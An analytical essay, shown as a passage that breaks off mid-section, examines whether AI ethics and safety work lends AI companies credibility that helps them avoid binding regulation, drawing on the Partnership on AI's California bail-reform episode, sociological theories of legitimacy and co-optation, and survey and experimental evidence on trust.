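# Do AI Safety and Ethics Efforts Legitimize the Industry They Are Meant to Constrain?

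## The accusation and where it came from

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also support much of the work meant to keep the technology ethical and safe. They employ ethicists and safety researchers, give money to universities, sit on the boards of nonprofits and let outside organisations test their models. Critics say this work gives the companies credibility that helps them avoid binding rules, meaning legal requirements with penalties. Defenders say it finds faults, changes products and makes regulation possible. The dispute is about legitimation, which here means anything that raises an organisation's standing with the public and officials, whether or not anyone intends it.

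Rodrigo Ochigame made one of the most detailed versions of the accusation in an essay for The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame claimed that academic talk of "ethical AI" was "aligned strategically" with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group. The group was led by Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, who also financed projects through a $27 million AI ethics fund that MIT ran with Harvard. Ochigame stopped working there in August 2019, when Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking. The scandal prompted the essay but is not the subject of its argument.

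Ochigame distinguishes three ways a state can treat a technology: it can pass no law and leave companies to their own principles, pass a moderate law that requires technical adjustments and costs the companies little, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame says the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the last, and that research on making algorithms "fair" or "unbiased" suits that position because it treats the product as something to adjust. The example is facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder legislation that would require tests for bias.

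### The Partnership on AI and the California bail bill

Most of Ochigame's first-hand evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described it as a forum for open discussion that would advance public understanding and formulate best practices. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the founders said they would not use it to lobby governments, at least for the moment.

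Outsiders soon joined the Partnership on AI. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) lists Carol Rose, head of the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), among the first nonprofit board members. Rose said she would leave if the Partnership proved toothless. Another new member, the economist Jason Furman, said that the United States needed more AI and would get it only "if people are comfortable with it". Furman thought the comfort would have to come from real improvements, some of them through public policy, but he was still a supporter saying at the outset that public acceptance was part of the purpose. By May 2017 the Partnership had enrolled Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Media Lab followed.

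The quarrel was over Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), a 2018 California law. It was to replace cash bail, under which defendants put up money to stay free until trial, with risk assessment tools. These are statistical models that turn facts about a person, such as criminal history, into a score. As EFF explained, every county would have to classify each arrested person as at low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime that endangered the public. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, had to work out the details, including how to deal with bias in the tools. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

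Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their own research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether. The tools usually learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which are poor measures of what a person has done or will do because they also reflect whom the police chose to stop. In the researchers' view, no technical adjustment could make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that the Partnership's draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting its problems as technical ones that better data could solve.

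Agreeing with a point of Ochigame's, another colleague wrote in an email that the Partnership's association with the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofit institutions "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", the sentence that later critics have quoted most. The colleague added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI" (the Partnership). The complaint is that the nonprofits' names make the coalition's statements look like the view of more than an industry, while the nonprofits get no control over those statements in return. The lack of control is essential to the complaint, because lending their names in exchange for control would be an ordinary bargain.

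Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership, say so publicly and form a rival alliance. The Media Lab stayed in, although Ito shared some of the criticism. In a message to David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire, he complained that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly.

### What the Partnership published

By the time it was published in April 2019, the text had grown into a report on such tools across the United States. Ochigame acknowledges that the staff responded to criticism of the draft. The staff added that many experts think it is unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this addition a "meek concession".

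The rest of what the Partnership released that month is more critical of the tools than that phrase suggests. Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), advised policymakers either to avoid risk assessments altogether in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways of meeting ten requirements first. In the same release, a policy analyst at Upturn, a member organisation that works on technology and civil rights, said that no American jurisdiction was close to meeting them. The Partnership's research director, Peter Eckersley, called the tools "extremely inaccurate" in KQED's *Report warns A.I. algorithms not quite ready for prime time*. The full *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* told legislators to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms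 as well as with what judges do now, which leaves open the option of having no tool at all.

The objectors did not get their way on one point. The report records no consensus on whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing, and it keeps the title "minimum requirements" for "responsible deployment", which implies that deployment could be responsible. How much else changed is uncertain, because Ochigame reports only colleagues' descriptions of the draft.

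Ochigame replies that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold risk assessment tools for pretrial use, so they gave up little by conceding on them. Facial recognition, which all five founding companies were involved in, would have been a better test. This is a good point, but it also weakens the original complaint. If the companies had nothing to sell in this market, the episode is poor evidence that they were shaping the draft to protect sales. At most, they had an interest in setting a precedent by getting officials used to the idea that a harmful algorithm should be fixed with a better one.

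The claim that nonprofits had no power also needs qualifying. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. The original funding, according to the same page, came from multi-year grants by six companies, the five founders and Apple, which joined them. Equal board seats give nonprofits power over the coalition but not over what member companies build or sell, and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 partly because of that limit.

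Membership did not keep the nonprofits quiet either. EFF sent the Judicial Council comments asking for meaningful restrictions on the tools. Human Rights Watch (2018) wrote that the proposed rules contained "no meaningful safeguards against abuse" of the tools. Upturn joined civil rights groups and the AI Now Institute in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, which called for substantial changes. The law never took effect because 56% of California voters rejected it in a November 2020 referendum (EPIC, *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*, 2020). We therefore can't tell from the outcome whether the Partnership's statement would have helped or hindered the tools' adoption.

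Ochigame does not accuse everyone involved of bad faith. Ochigame says the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had honest personal intentions, though Microsoft encouraged her work on algorithmic fairness for business reasons. Ochigame also quotes Ito's recollection that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive", and calls some AI ethics research "useful and nuanced". The participants' sincerity matters little to Ochigame's claim, which is about what the field as a whole did. The essay is Ochigame's own account as a participant, based on emails Ochigame selected, and neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment.

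### The bodies involved

In this debate, a *lab* is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An *institute* is a university centre or nonprofit that studies, teaches or advises on AI, such as the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford or, despite its name, the MIT Media Lab.

Labs have ethics and safety teams. Ethics teams have mostly studied harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety teams study whether a model could do something dangerous and whether it will act as its developers intend, a problem known as alignment. Labs pay these teams, but team members sometimes criticize the labs in public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic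 had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Nonprofit coalitions bring companies and civil society groups together. The Partnership on AI is still the standard example, and it still takes money from both companies and philanthropy, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test a lab's models or safety practices.

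Philanthropic funders pay for much of what the companies do not. One coalition of them, Humanity AI, plans to spend $500 million over five years and has made a grant to the Partnership on AI. Philanthropic money is not always far from the industry, however. Most of the money in Ito's fund came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as Ochigame's essay discloses.)

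Organisations also move between these categories. OpenAI joined the Partnership in 2017 as a nonprofit, represented by Dario Amodei. OpenAI is now one of the largest labs, and Amodei runs another, Anthropic.

### From AI ethics to AI safety

Ochigame was writing near the height of the first wave of criticism. During 2018 Microsoft and Google published principles or practices for responsible AI, and Facebook and IBM announced tools for detecting bias. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger said, in remarks reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), that companies had built an industry of "ethics washing", a show of ethical activity that does not really constrain them, to stall regulation. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti then warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that the critics risked dismissing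 moral philosophy along with the companies' misuse of it.

The comparisons grew harsher in 2020. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla likened technology companies' funding of ethics research to the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and compared the Partnership to the Council for Tobacco Research, as VentureBeat reported. That December, Google fired Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on its AI ethics staff. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection on the money behind AI ethics, reprinted Ochigame's essay. Its editors acknowledged that the book had begun with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars and that they had noticed AI ethics was "eminently fundable".

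In 2023, public attention shifted towards more capable AI systems and the risk of losing control of them. That spring, an open letter asked labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and Microsoft disbanded one of its ethics teams. Critics turned the accusation on AI safety, and it split into more than one version.

One version of the accusation is close to Ochigame's. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the journalist Judd Legum, in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), called the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Another version nearly reverses the charge, claiming that labs talk about danger because they want regulation that only large companies can satisfy. Matthew Petti makes a related libertarian argument in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less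 safe* (2026), which says that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent. Critics have also targeted evaluators. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a partisan attack, places METR among the "ostensibly neutral experts" who want to oversee the technology.

Safety work cannot both prevent and bring about the same rule. But much of both branches can fit Ochigame's scheme, because Ochigame already noted in the essay that some big firms might prefer mild regulation to none, since they are better able to pay for compliance. The important question is therefore which kind of rule safety work makes more likely.

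The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all of these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at 10% or more. He adds that lab leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products, but not against Ochigame's claim, which allows that everyone is sincere. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups have been spreading the story that AI safety is a corporate "psyop" because they want to keep AI unregulated. If Johnston is right, the accusation can also serve companies that want no rules.

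In late 2018 the Partnership's staff were drafting advice for a state body that makes rules for courts, and that body also heard from several other groups. Outside evaluators now have a more direct place in government policy. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai had already seen a "giant loophole" in the arrangement, over the question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this sort of assurance, so she has an interest in the answer. An audit could influence officials more than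 the Media Lab's name on a joint statement ever did, because an official who has no other way to inspect a model may treat a favourable audit as a reason to leave the company alone.

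## What legitimation means, and what it is not

An official who leaves a lab alone after reading a favourable audit may be right or wrong to do so, depending on how safe the lab is and whether the audit could have been unfavourable. "Legitimation" covers both cases, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the word as if it covered only the mistaken one.

Sociologists of organisations borrowed the idea of legitimacy from the study of states. Most use the definition in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which describes it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later chapter that Suchman co-wrote, leaves out "desirable" because the word invites confusion with reputation and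 status. People can dislike their electricity company, for example, without doubting that it should exist.

Suchman distinguishes three types of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a hospital accepts a lab because the lab's model saves staff time. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar that people don't think of alternatives, as when nobody thinks to ask whether private companies should build AI systems at all. Ethics and safety work mostly affects moral legitimacy. Ochigame's complaint about risk assessment tools was partly about cognitive legitimacy, because people who debate how to make a risk score fair take it for granted that courts will use one.

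Deephouse and colleagues also sort organisations by how secure their legitimacy is. Nobody has examined an "accepted" organisation lately, a "proper" one has recently passed a deliberate check, a "debated" one faces active disagreement, and an "illegitimate" one is widely thought to need radical reform or closure. In their example, shoppers take an old food company for granted while government inspectors keep checking it, so its legitimacy is less secure with the inspectors, even after it passes. AI labs are still debated. A good audit may make a lab look proper, but regular audits also stop people from taking the lab for granted, which is one reason not to assume that every audit benefits the company.

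### Being accepted and deserving it

Max Weber, the German sociologist, held that a system of power is legitimate when the people involved believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this the descriptive concept and contrasts it with a normative one, which requires power to meet some standard of justification regardless of what people believe. A company can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A lab that hides a dangerous test result may be widely accepted without deserving it, and a careful lab may lose acceptance because of what its competitors did.

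In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argues that if legitimacy were only belief, rulers who lost it would merely have failed to persuade people, and poor public relations would explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. He proposes instead that power is legitimate when people's beliefs could justify it. An investigator can therefore compare how the power works with the society's own standards, without polling anyone. British elections, in his view, were losing legitimacy because seats in parliament matched votes less and less closely, even though voters had not changed their minds about representation and most had not yet complained.

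An AI lab can therefore have a legitimacy problem that surveys do not detect. Suppose the public expects any company with a dangerous product to let outsiders inspect it. A lab that refuses is failing to meet that expectation even if its approval ratings are high, and a scandal would only expose a failure that already existed.

For Beetham, legitimacy requires rules that shared beliefs can justify, but those under the power must also show consent by some public act, such as voting or swearing an oath. He says such acts confer legitimacy whatever their motive, partly because the powerful can point to them when dealing with third parties. He was writing about people subject to a power, and a nonprofit that joins an industry coalition is not in that position, but the mechanism is similar. The Partnership on AI's member companies could point to the ACLU's Carol Rose on the board, whatever her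 reservations.

### Decoupling, symbolic compliance and co-optation

Deephouse and colleagues report that legitimate organisations can pursue their business largely unquestioned, while those whose legitimacy is debated have less freedom and are monitored more closely. They also cite studies of Toronto nonprofits in which those with more endorsements and more ties to other organisations survived longer. This is fair evidence that endorsements help, but a small charity needs them more than Google does, and the studies measured survival rather than whether organisations avoided regulation.

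*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that an organisation can gain legitimacy by adopting the offices and procedures that people expect, even if these don't improve its work. Expected procedures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep both and loosen the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. For example, society expects a hospital to employ qualified doctors who follow accepted procedures, so the hospital counts as doing its job when it treats patients, whether or not they are cured. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, which would show whether the procedures work. The equivalent in an AI lab would be a safety team that writes good reports for managers who never delay a product because of them.

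Decoupling does not require cynicism. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people place in these structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes. They take no position on whether the arrangement is good or bad for society. They predict that decoupled organisations will avoid inspection, because inspectors find discrepancies. This suggests that a lab is behaving unlike a decoupled organisation if it lets outsiders run tests it might fail and publish the results. This is only a rough test, because Meyer and Rowan add that inspection itself can become a ceremony, and because their paper offers a theory with illustrations but no measurements.

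Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the expectation comes from a statute. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called such structures symbolic because they show attention to the law, whether or not they change how the employer treats anyone. When they change little, the result is *symbolic compliance*. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues found that federal judges had increasingly deferred to these structures, taking their existence as a sign of fair treatment without closely examining whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. For AI, this is a more serious worry than a weak voluntary code because it can happen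 after a binding rule has passed. A company could satisfy a law that requires a "safety framework" by writing a document, without changing how it develops AI.

An organisation *co-opts* outsiders, in Philip Selznick's definition, when it brings them into its leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability or existence. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor part of the American South. The TVA needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' organisation. It got the support, but these allies favoured better-off farmers, set the TVA against other federal farm agencies and helped defeat its plan to keep wide belts of public land around its reservoirs.

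The outsiders in this story changed the organisation that took them in, which people tend to forget when they call a researcher or a nonprofit "co-opted". Selznick called this kind of co-optation informal. He called it formal when outsiders publicly share responsibility for decisions but get no real power over them. The complaint that the Partnership on AI's nonprofits lent their names and controlled nothing describes formal co-optation. To tell which kind has occurred, we have to look at who got their way in actual decisions.

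### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, made an early version of the charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). Parviainen, in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, sums up Wagner's view as "ethics is the new industry self-regulation". A related practice is ethics shopping, in which a company adopts whichever of the available lists of principles restrict it least.

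In remarks reported by Times Higher Education, Metzinger defined ethics washing by its purpose, which was to stall regulation. That makes the charge hard to prove, because an accuser has to know the company's motive. A more useful definition is that a company is *ethics washing* when it presents some ethical activity as constraining it and the activity does not. On this definition, a manager can engage in ethics washing in good faith, and a company that publishes principles while admitting that they bind nobody is not ethics washing.

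Metzinger was one of 52 experts whom the European Union appointed to write ethical guidelines for AI. He called the result "strongly industry-dominated" and said it had "no real normative substance" when it came to concrete recommendations. In the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that April, he wrote that he had spent months helping to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Industry members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines describe these uses only as concerns.

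Yet Metzinger also told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were the "best thing we have on the planet right now". Later events support both his criticism and his praise. In 2024 the EU passed its AI Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring, with large fines for violations, and cites the expert group's guidelines in its preamble. This shows that a weak document influenced by industry does not always prevent a binding rule. It does not prove that the guidelines helped, since a ban might have come sooner without them.

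*Safetywashing*, in its broad sense, is the same practice with safety in place of ethics. A lab might set up a safety team, feature it in interviews and give it no say over releases. A charge of safetywashing is harder to settle than one of greenwashing, because investigators can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers still disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe. A lab that works mainly on bias and offensive output may be avoiding the harder problems, or its staff may sincerely think these are the problems that matter. In the second case, the lab and its critics disagree about priorities, and it would be wrong to call that safetywashing.

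The word "safetywashing" also has a technical sense. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues use it to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. For example, a larger model usually gets more factual questions right, and its developers may report this as progress in honesty, although the model has only learned more facts. Academics with no product to sell can mislabel gains this way by mistake.

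### Capture and institutional corruption

Washing concerns what a company tells its audience, while *capture* happens when a body that is supposed to serve the public, such as a regulator, comes to serve the industry it studies or oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulator's agreement with a company does not by itself prove capture, since the company may be right. Critics have to show that the regulator decides differently than it would if it served the public.

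The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses *institutional corruption* to mean a systematic influence, legal and often accepted, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. His main example is the US Congress, whose members depend on campaign donors although few of them take bribes. Lessig also includes damage to an institution's trustworthiness when its purpose depends on trust. A university centre that depends on funding from an AI lab could therefore be corrupt in this sense even if all its findings were correct, because readers would have no good way of knowing that they were.

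| Term | Needs deception? | Needs money? | Needs a changed decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | No | No | No, higher standing is enough |
| Decoupling, symbolic compliance | No | No | No, the work can go on as before |
| Ethics washing, broad safetywashing | Needs a misleading claim, perhaps a sincere one | No | No |
| Technical safetywashing | Needs a mislabelled result, perhaps an honest error | No | No |
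| Co-optation | No | No | Yes, by the critics, their host or both |
| Capture | No | No, though jobs and fees can be the route | Yes, by the captured body |
| Institutional corruption | No | No, though money is Lessig's main case | No, lost trustworthiness can be enough |

None of these strictly needs money, so a donation does not establish any of them. The names on a coalition's website don't either. Critics who allege capture or co-optation should show a decision that would otherwise have gone differently, which is much harder to find than a list of funders.

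### The attack on ethics itself

Once companies had ethics boards, some critics began to equate "ethics" with those boards. Bietti calls this *ethics bashing* and traces it to three mistakes. Critics see moral philosophy as a communications strategy or a cover for bad behaviour. They assume people must choose between moral philosophy and political representation or organising. And they dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. Bietti sees ethics as a way to examine and compare policies, including self-regulation, without favouring any particular arrangement, voluntary or legal.

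This seems right, and the critics' argument depends on it. Someone who says that a company uses ethics to escape its obligations has already taken a moral position on what the company owes.

The legal and political theorist Gijs van Maanen accepts that a company's use of ethics differs from ethical inquiry. But in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022), he argues that if companies can misuse a kind of ethics so easily, something is probably wrong with it. He criticizes lists of principles because principles such as fairness and transparency are general enough to suit almost any product, and because companies take more part in writing the lists than in enforcing them. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour, though he does not assume the result would hold everywhere.

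Van Maanen contrasts these lists with a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members had very different backgrounds but usually agreed about what to do in a particular case. They began to disagree when they turned to the principles behind their answers. He concludes that ethicists should start from cases and ask political questions adapted from the philosopher Raymond Geuss: who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when is the right time to act, and how do those in charge justify themselves? He also adds the question of whom to act with. Applied to S.B. 10, these questions would have led directly to who gains from a risk score, which a list of ten requirements can leave out.

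Van Maanen wants to continue the inquiry but call it "politics" instead of "ethics", because he thinks public relations departments will find the new name harder to co-opt. Parviainen disagrees and thinks academic ethics can and should deal with power, in cooperation with other disciplines. She is more convincing on this point. Companies can put "justice" and "empowerment" in a brochure as easily as "fairness", and nothing in van Maanen's history of moral philosophy shows that they would take longer to co-opt "politics" than "ethics". His point about lists of principles still holds, because any company can easily sign a principle that rules out no actual product.

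### Four test cases

Suppose a researcher publishes a good method for finding flaws in AI models, and a lab's sales staff put the paper on a slide. If customers then think better of the lab, the paper has helped to legitimate it, though nobody has done anything wrong. If the slide implies that the lab's product passed a test that was never run, the sales staff are safetywashing, but the researcher is not. The researcher can reasonably object to a dishonest slide, but can do little about an honest one short of not publishing.

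A false safety claim that nobody believes seems to be failed washing, with no legitimation. Metzinger's example comes close. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre. Metzinger told Times Higher Education that "nobody believes" the initiative was sincere, and he thought the university had badly damaged its reputation by taking the money. If he was right on both counts, the gift hurt the university's standing without improving Facebook's.

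However, a claim can confer legitimacy without being believed. Meyer and Rowan observe that companies commission economic forecasts that perhaps no one reads or believes. The forecasts still help when a plan fails, because managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An official who privately doubts a lab's safety certificate may rely on it for the same reason. People also go along with an arrangement because they presume that others accept it. The sociology article *Legitimacy as a social process* traces this idea to Weber and distinguishes a person's own approval of an order, its "propriety", from the sense of being obliged to obey it, its "validity". So a false claim stops conferring legitimacy entirely only when everyone can see that everyone else disbelieves it too. This is a good reason for critics to say openly what many people already think.

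A critic who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon also tells investors and generals that the model is capable. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the industry's inflated claims. Such criticism may raise a lab's pragmatic legitimacy with buyers while lowering its moral legitimacy with the public. But people can believe that a technology is powerful without believing that a company is fit to control it, and their belief in its power often leads them to demand rules. If every warning counted as legitimation, critics could avoid legitimizing the labs only by staying silent, which would suit the labs better than criticism.

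The remaining case is a company that becomes safer and is trusted more for it. This is legitimation by definition, and there is nothing wrong with it. Deephouse and colleagues describe how British Columbia decided to give timber access only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards in their own and their subcontractors' operations. Contractors who met the standard gained standing with the province and the business that came with it. The policy was meant to work through this reward, since a company that gets no credit for improving has less reason to improve. A lab that submits to a demanding evaluation and fixes what the evaluators find has likewise earned its credit, even if credit was its executives' main motive.

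Christoph Lütge, who headed the Munich centre, similarly told Times Higher Education that even if we doubt a company's motives, what counts is the outcome, including the effect on policy. His critics can accept that standard and still object, because trust in a company can rise by more than its improvements justify. Boyd, who studies corporate communication, separates the legitimacy of a whole enterprise from the legitimacy of a particular action, such as moving production from one city to another. Approval of an action can spread to the enterprise. A company that makes its facial recognition equally accurate for all groups deserves credit for the accuracy, but it has not shown that the police should use facial recognition. A legislator who drops a proposed ban because the bias is gone gives the company credit for having shown both.

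## The argument premise by premise

A legislator who drops a ban because a company has fixed its product's bias is doing what critics of AI ethics and safety work fear. For that fear to become an argument against the work, five claims have to be true:

1. Labs need the public and officials to accept them.
2. Institutes and safety researchers have credibility that labs lack.
3. Working with these people passes some of their credibility to the labs.
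4. The added credibility makes binding rules less likely, or weaker.
5. The public loses more from the missing or weaker rules than it gains from what the work itself achieves.

If all five premises are true, the work on balance helps the industry escape constraint. Critics spend most of their effort on the first four, but those show only that the work does some harm, as many worthwhile things do. The claims about credibility are also matters of degree. If the labs gain only a little credibility from the work, and lawmakers respond only slightly to that gain, the combined effect on rules could be too small to matter.

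### Whether labs need acceptance, and who can supply it

AI labs need officials to accept them because officials can stop them, and the public would let officials do so. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 American adults, 80% of whom wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky AI system. Verasight's longer account, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reports that 69% also backed a proposal to make AI companies hand half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A company facing such opinion has good reason to look for respected allies. Public disapproval can also restrain a company without a law. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) recounts that Facebook once paused a feature that recognised faces in users' photos after a backlash.

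The premise is weaker for customers. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, mentions evidence that consumers watch prices and don't care much about corporate responsibility. People can distrust a lab and still use its chatbot every day. The premise is therefore easier to defend if it is limited to labs needing acceptance from officials, and from the public mainly as voters.

There is good evidence that outsiders have credibility that labs lack. In the same survey, 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release. 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of labs, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies'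 self-assessments, and even to direct testing by the government.

However, people can want independent experts without trusting any particular ones. During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over a model, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to judge a model's safety, and 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. If most people had no view on that, few are likely to be able to tell AI institutes apart. Legislators' staff and journalists know the names, so an institute can probably lend more credibility with them than with the public.

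### Whether credibility passes to the labs

The most relevant experiments are about labels and pledges. In *Ethics and Illusions*, a laboratory study of auctions, sellers knew more than buyers about what they were selling and issued a public report before the bidding. Sellers who signed an ethical statement misreported as much as before, but buyers trusted them more, and prices often moved in the sellers' favour. The buyers consistently failed to correct for this. The study clearly shows that an ethical gesture can earn undeserved trust. But because the sellers vouched for themselves, it doesn't show what an outsider's endorsement would add.

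de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, came closer to AI. In three experiments they described AI systems to people, with or without a label certifying the system as trustworthy. The label increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it did more than a plain one. The samples weren't representative. The first experiment used 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of under 28, and about two thirds of them lived in Germany. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. Some of the credibility that one company gains this way therefore comes at its competitors' expense, which matters here because a binding rule usually covers the whole industry.

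Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, got a different result in a preregistered online study. Seals of trust generally had no effect on how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust did rise among those who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the critics' premise rather well, because an institution can only pass on credibility it already has. However, people who trust institutions may also be more trusting in general, so the seal may explain less of the increase than it seems to.

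These studies measured trust in products, but Prissé and colleagues asked about companies, which is more relevant to the argument. They showed 600 people in Singapore 40 short descriptions each of imaginary AI companies and analysed the grades people gave to the last 27, treating the first 13 as practice. The descriptions varied in five ways, including whose standards the company followed and how much it explained about its technology. Companies scored 0.47 points higher if they followed national industry standards rather than their own, and 0.62 points higher if they followed international standards. Companies that fully explained how their technology worked scored 1.82 points higher than those that explained nothing.

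In that experiment, outside standards raised trust in a company about a third as much as its own openness did. This counts somewhat against the critics, since it suggests that labs can earn a good deal of trust without relying on outsiders' credibility. But participants only read that the company provided an explanation of its technology and never saw one, so a company could earn this kind of trust with documents that nobody outside it understands.

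Outside assessment can also lower trust. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had 102 people rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that gave the product a low, intermediate or high rating for data security and privacy. Trust rose with the rating, and people trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating. People would therefore trust a company with poor security more if its product had no label. A company that can decide whether the label appears will show only a good one. Association with an evaluator is thus most likely to make a lab look good when the lab controls which findings are published.

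Supporters of outside review accept that it can help a company's reputation, and some cite this as a reason for companies to agree to it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that labs should let outsiders check whether they follow their own safety policies, and lists a stronger long-term reputation as a likely benefit. It also says the reviews would probably improve compliance, partly because employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. If that's right, the lab will have earned at least some of the added credibility.

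None of these experiments tested the premise itself, that officials think better of a lab because a known institute or researcher works with it. This probably happens to some extent, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

### Whether credibility weakens rules

The best experimental evidence that voluntary efforts reduce support for laws comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argued in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) that companies can head off stricter government regulation by adopting modest restrictions themselves. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and, with help from the conservation group Audubon, environmental activists.

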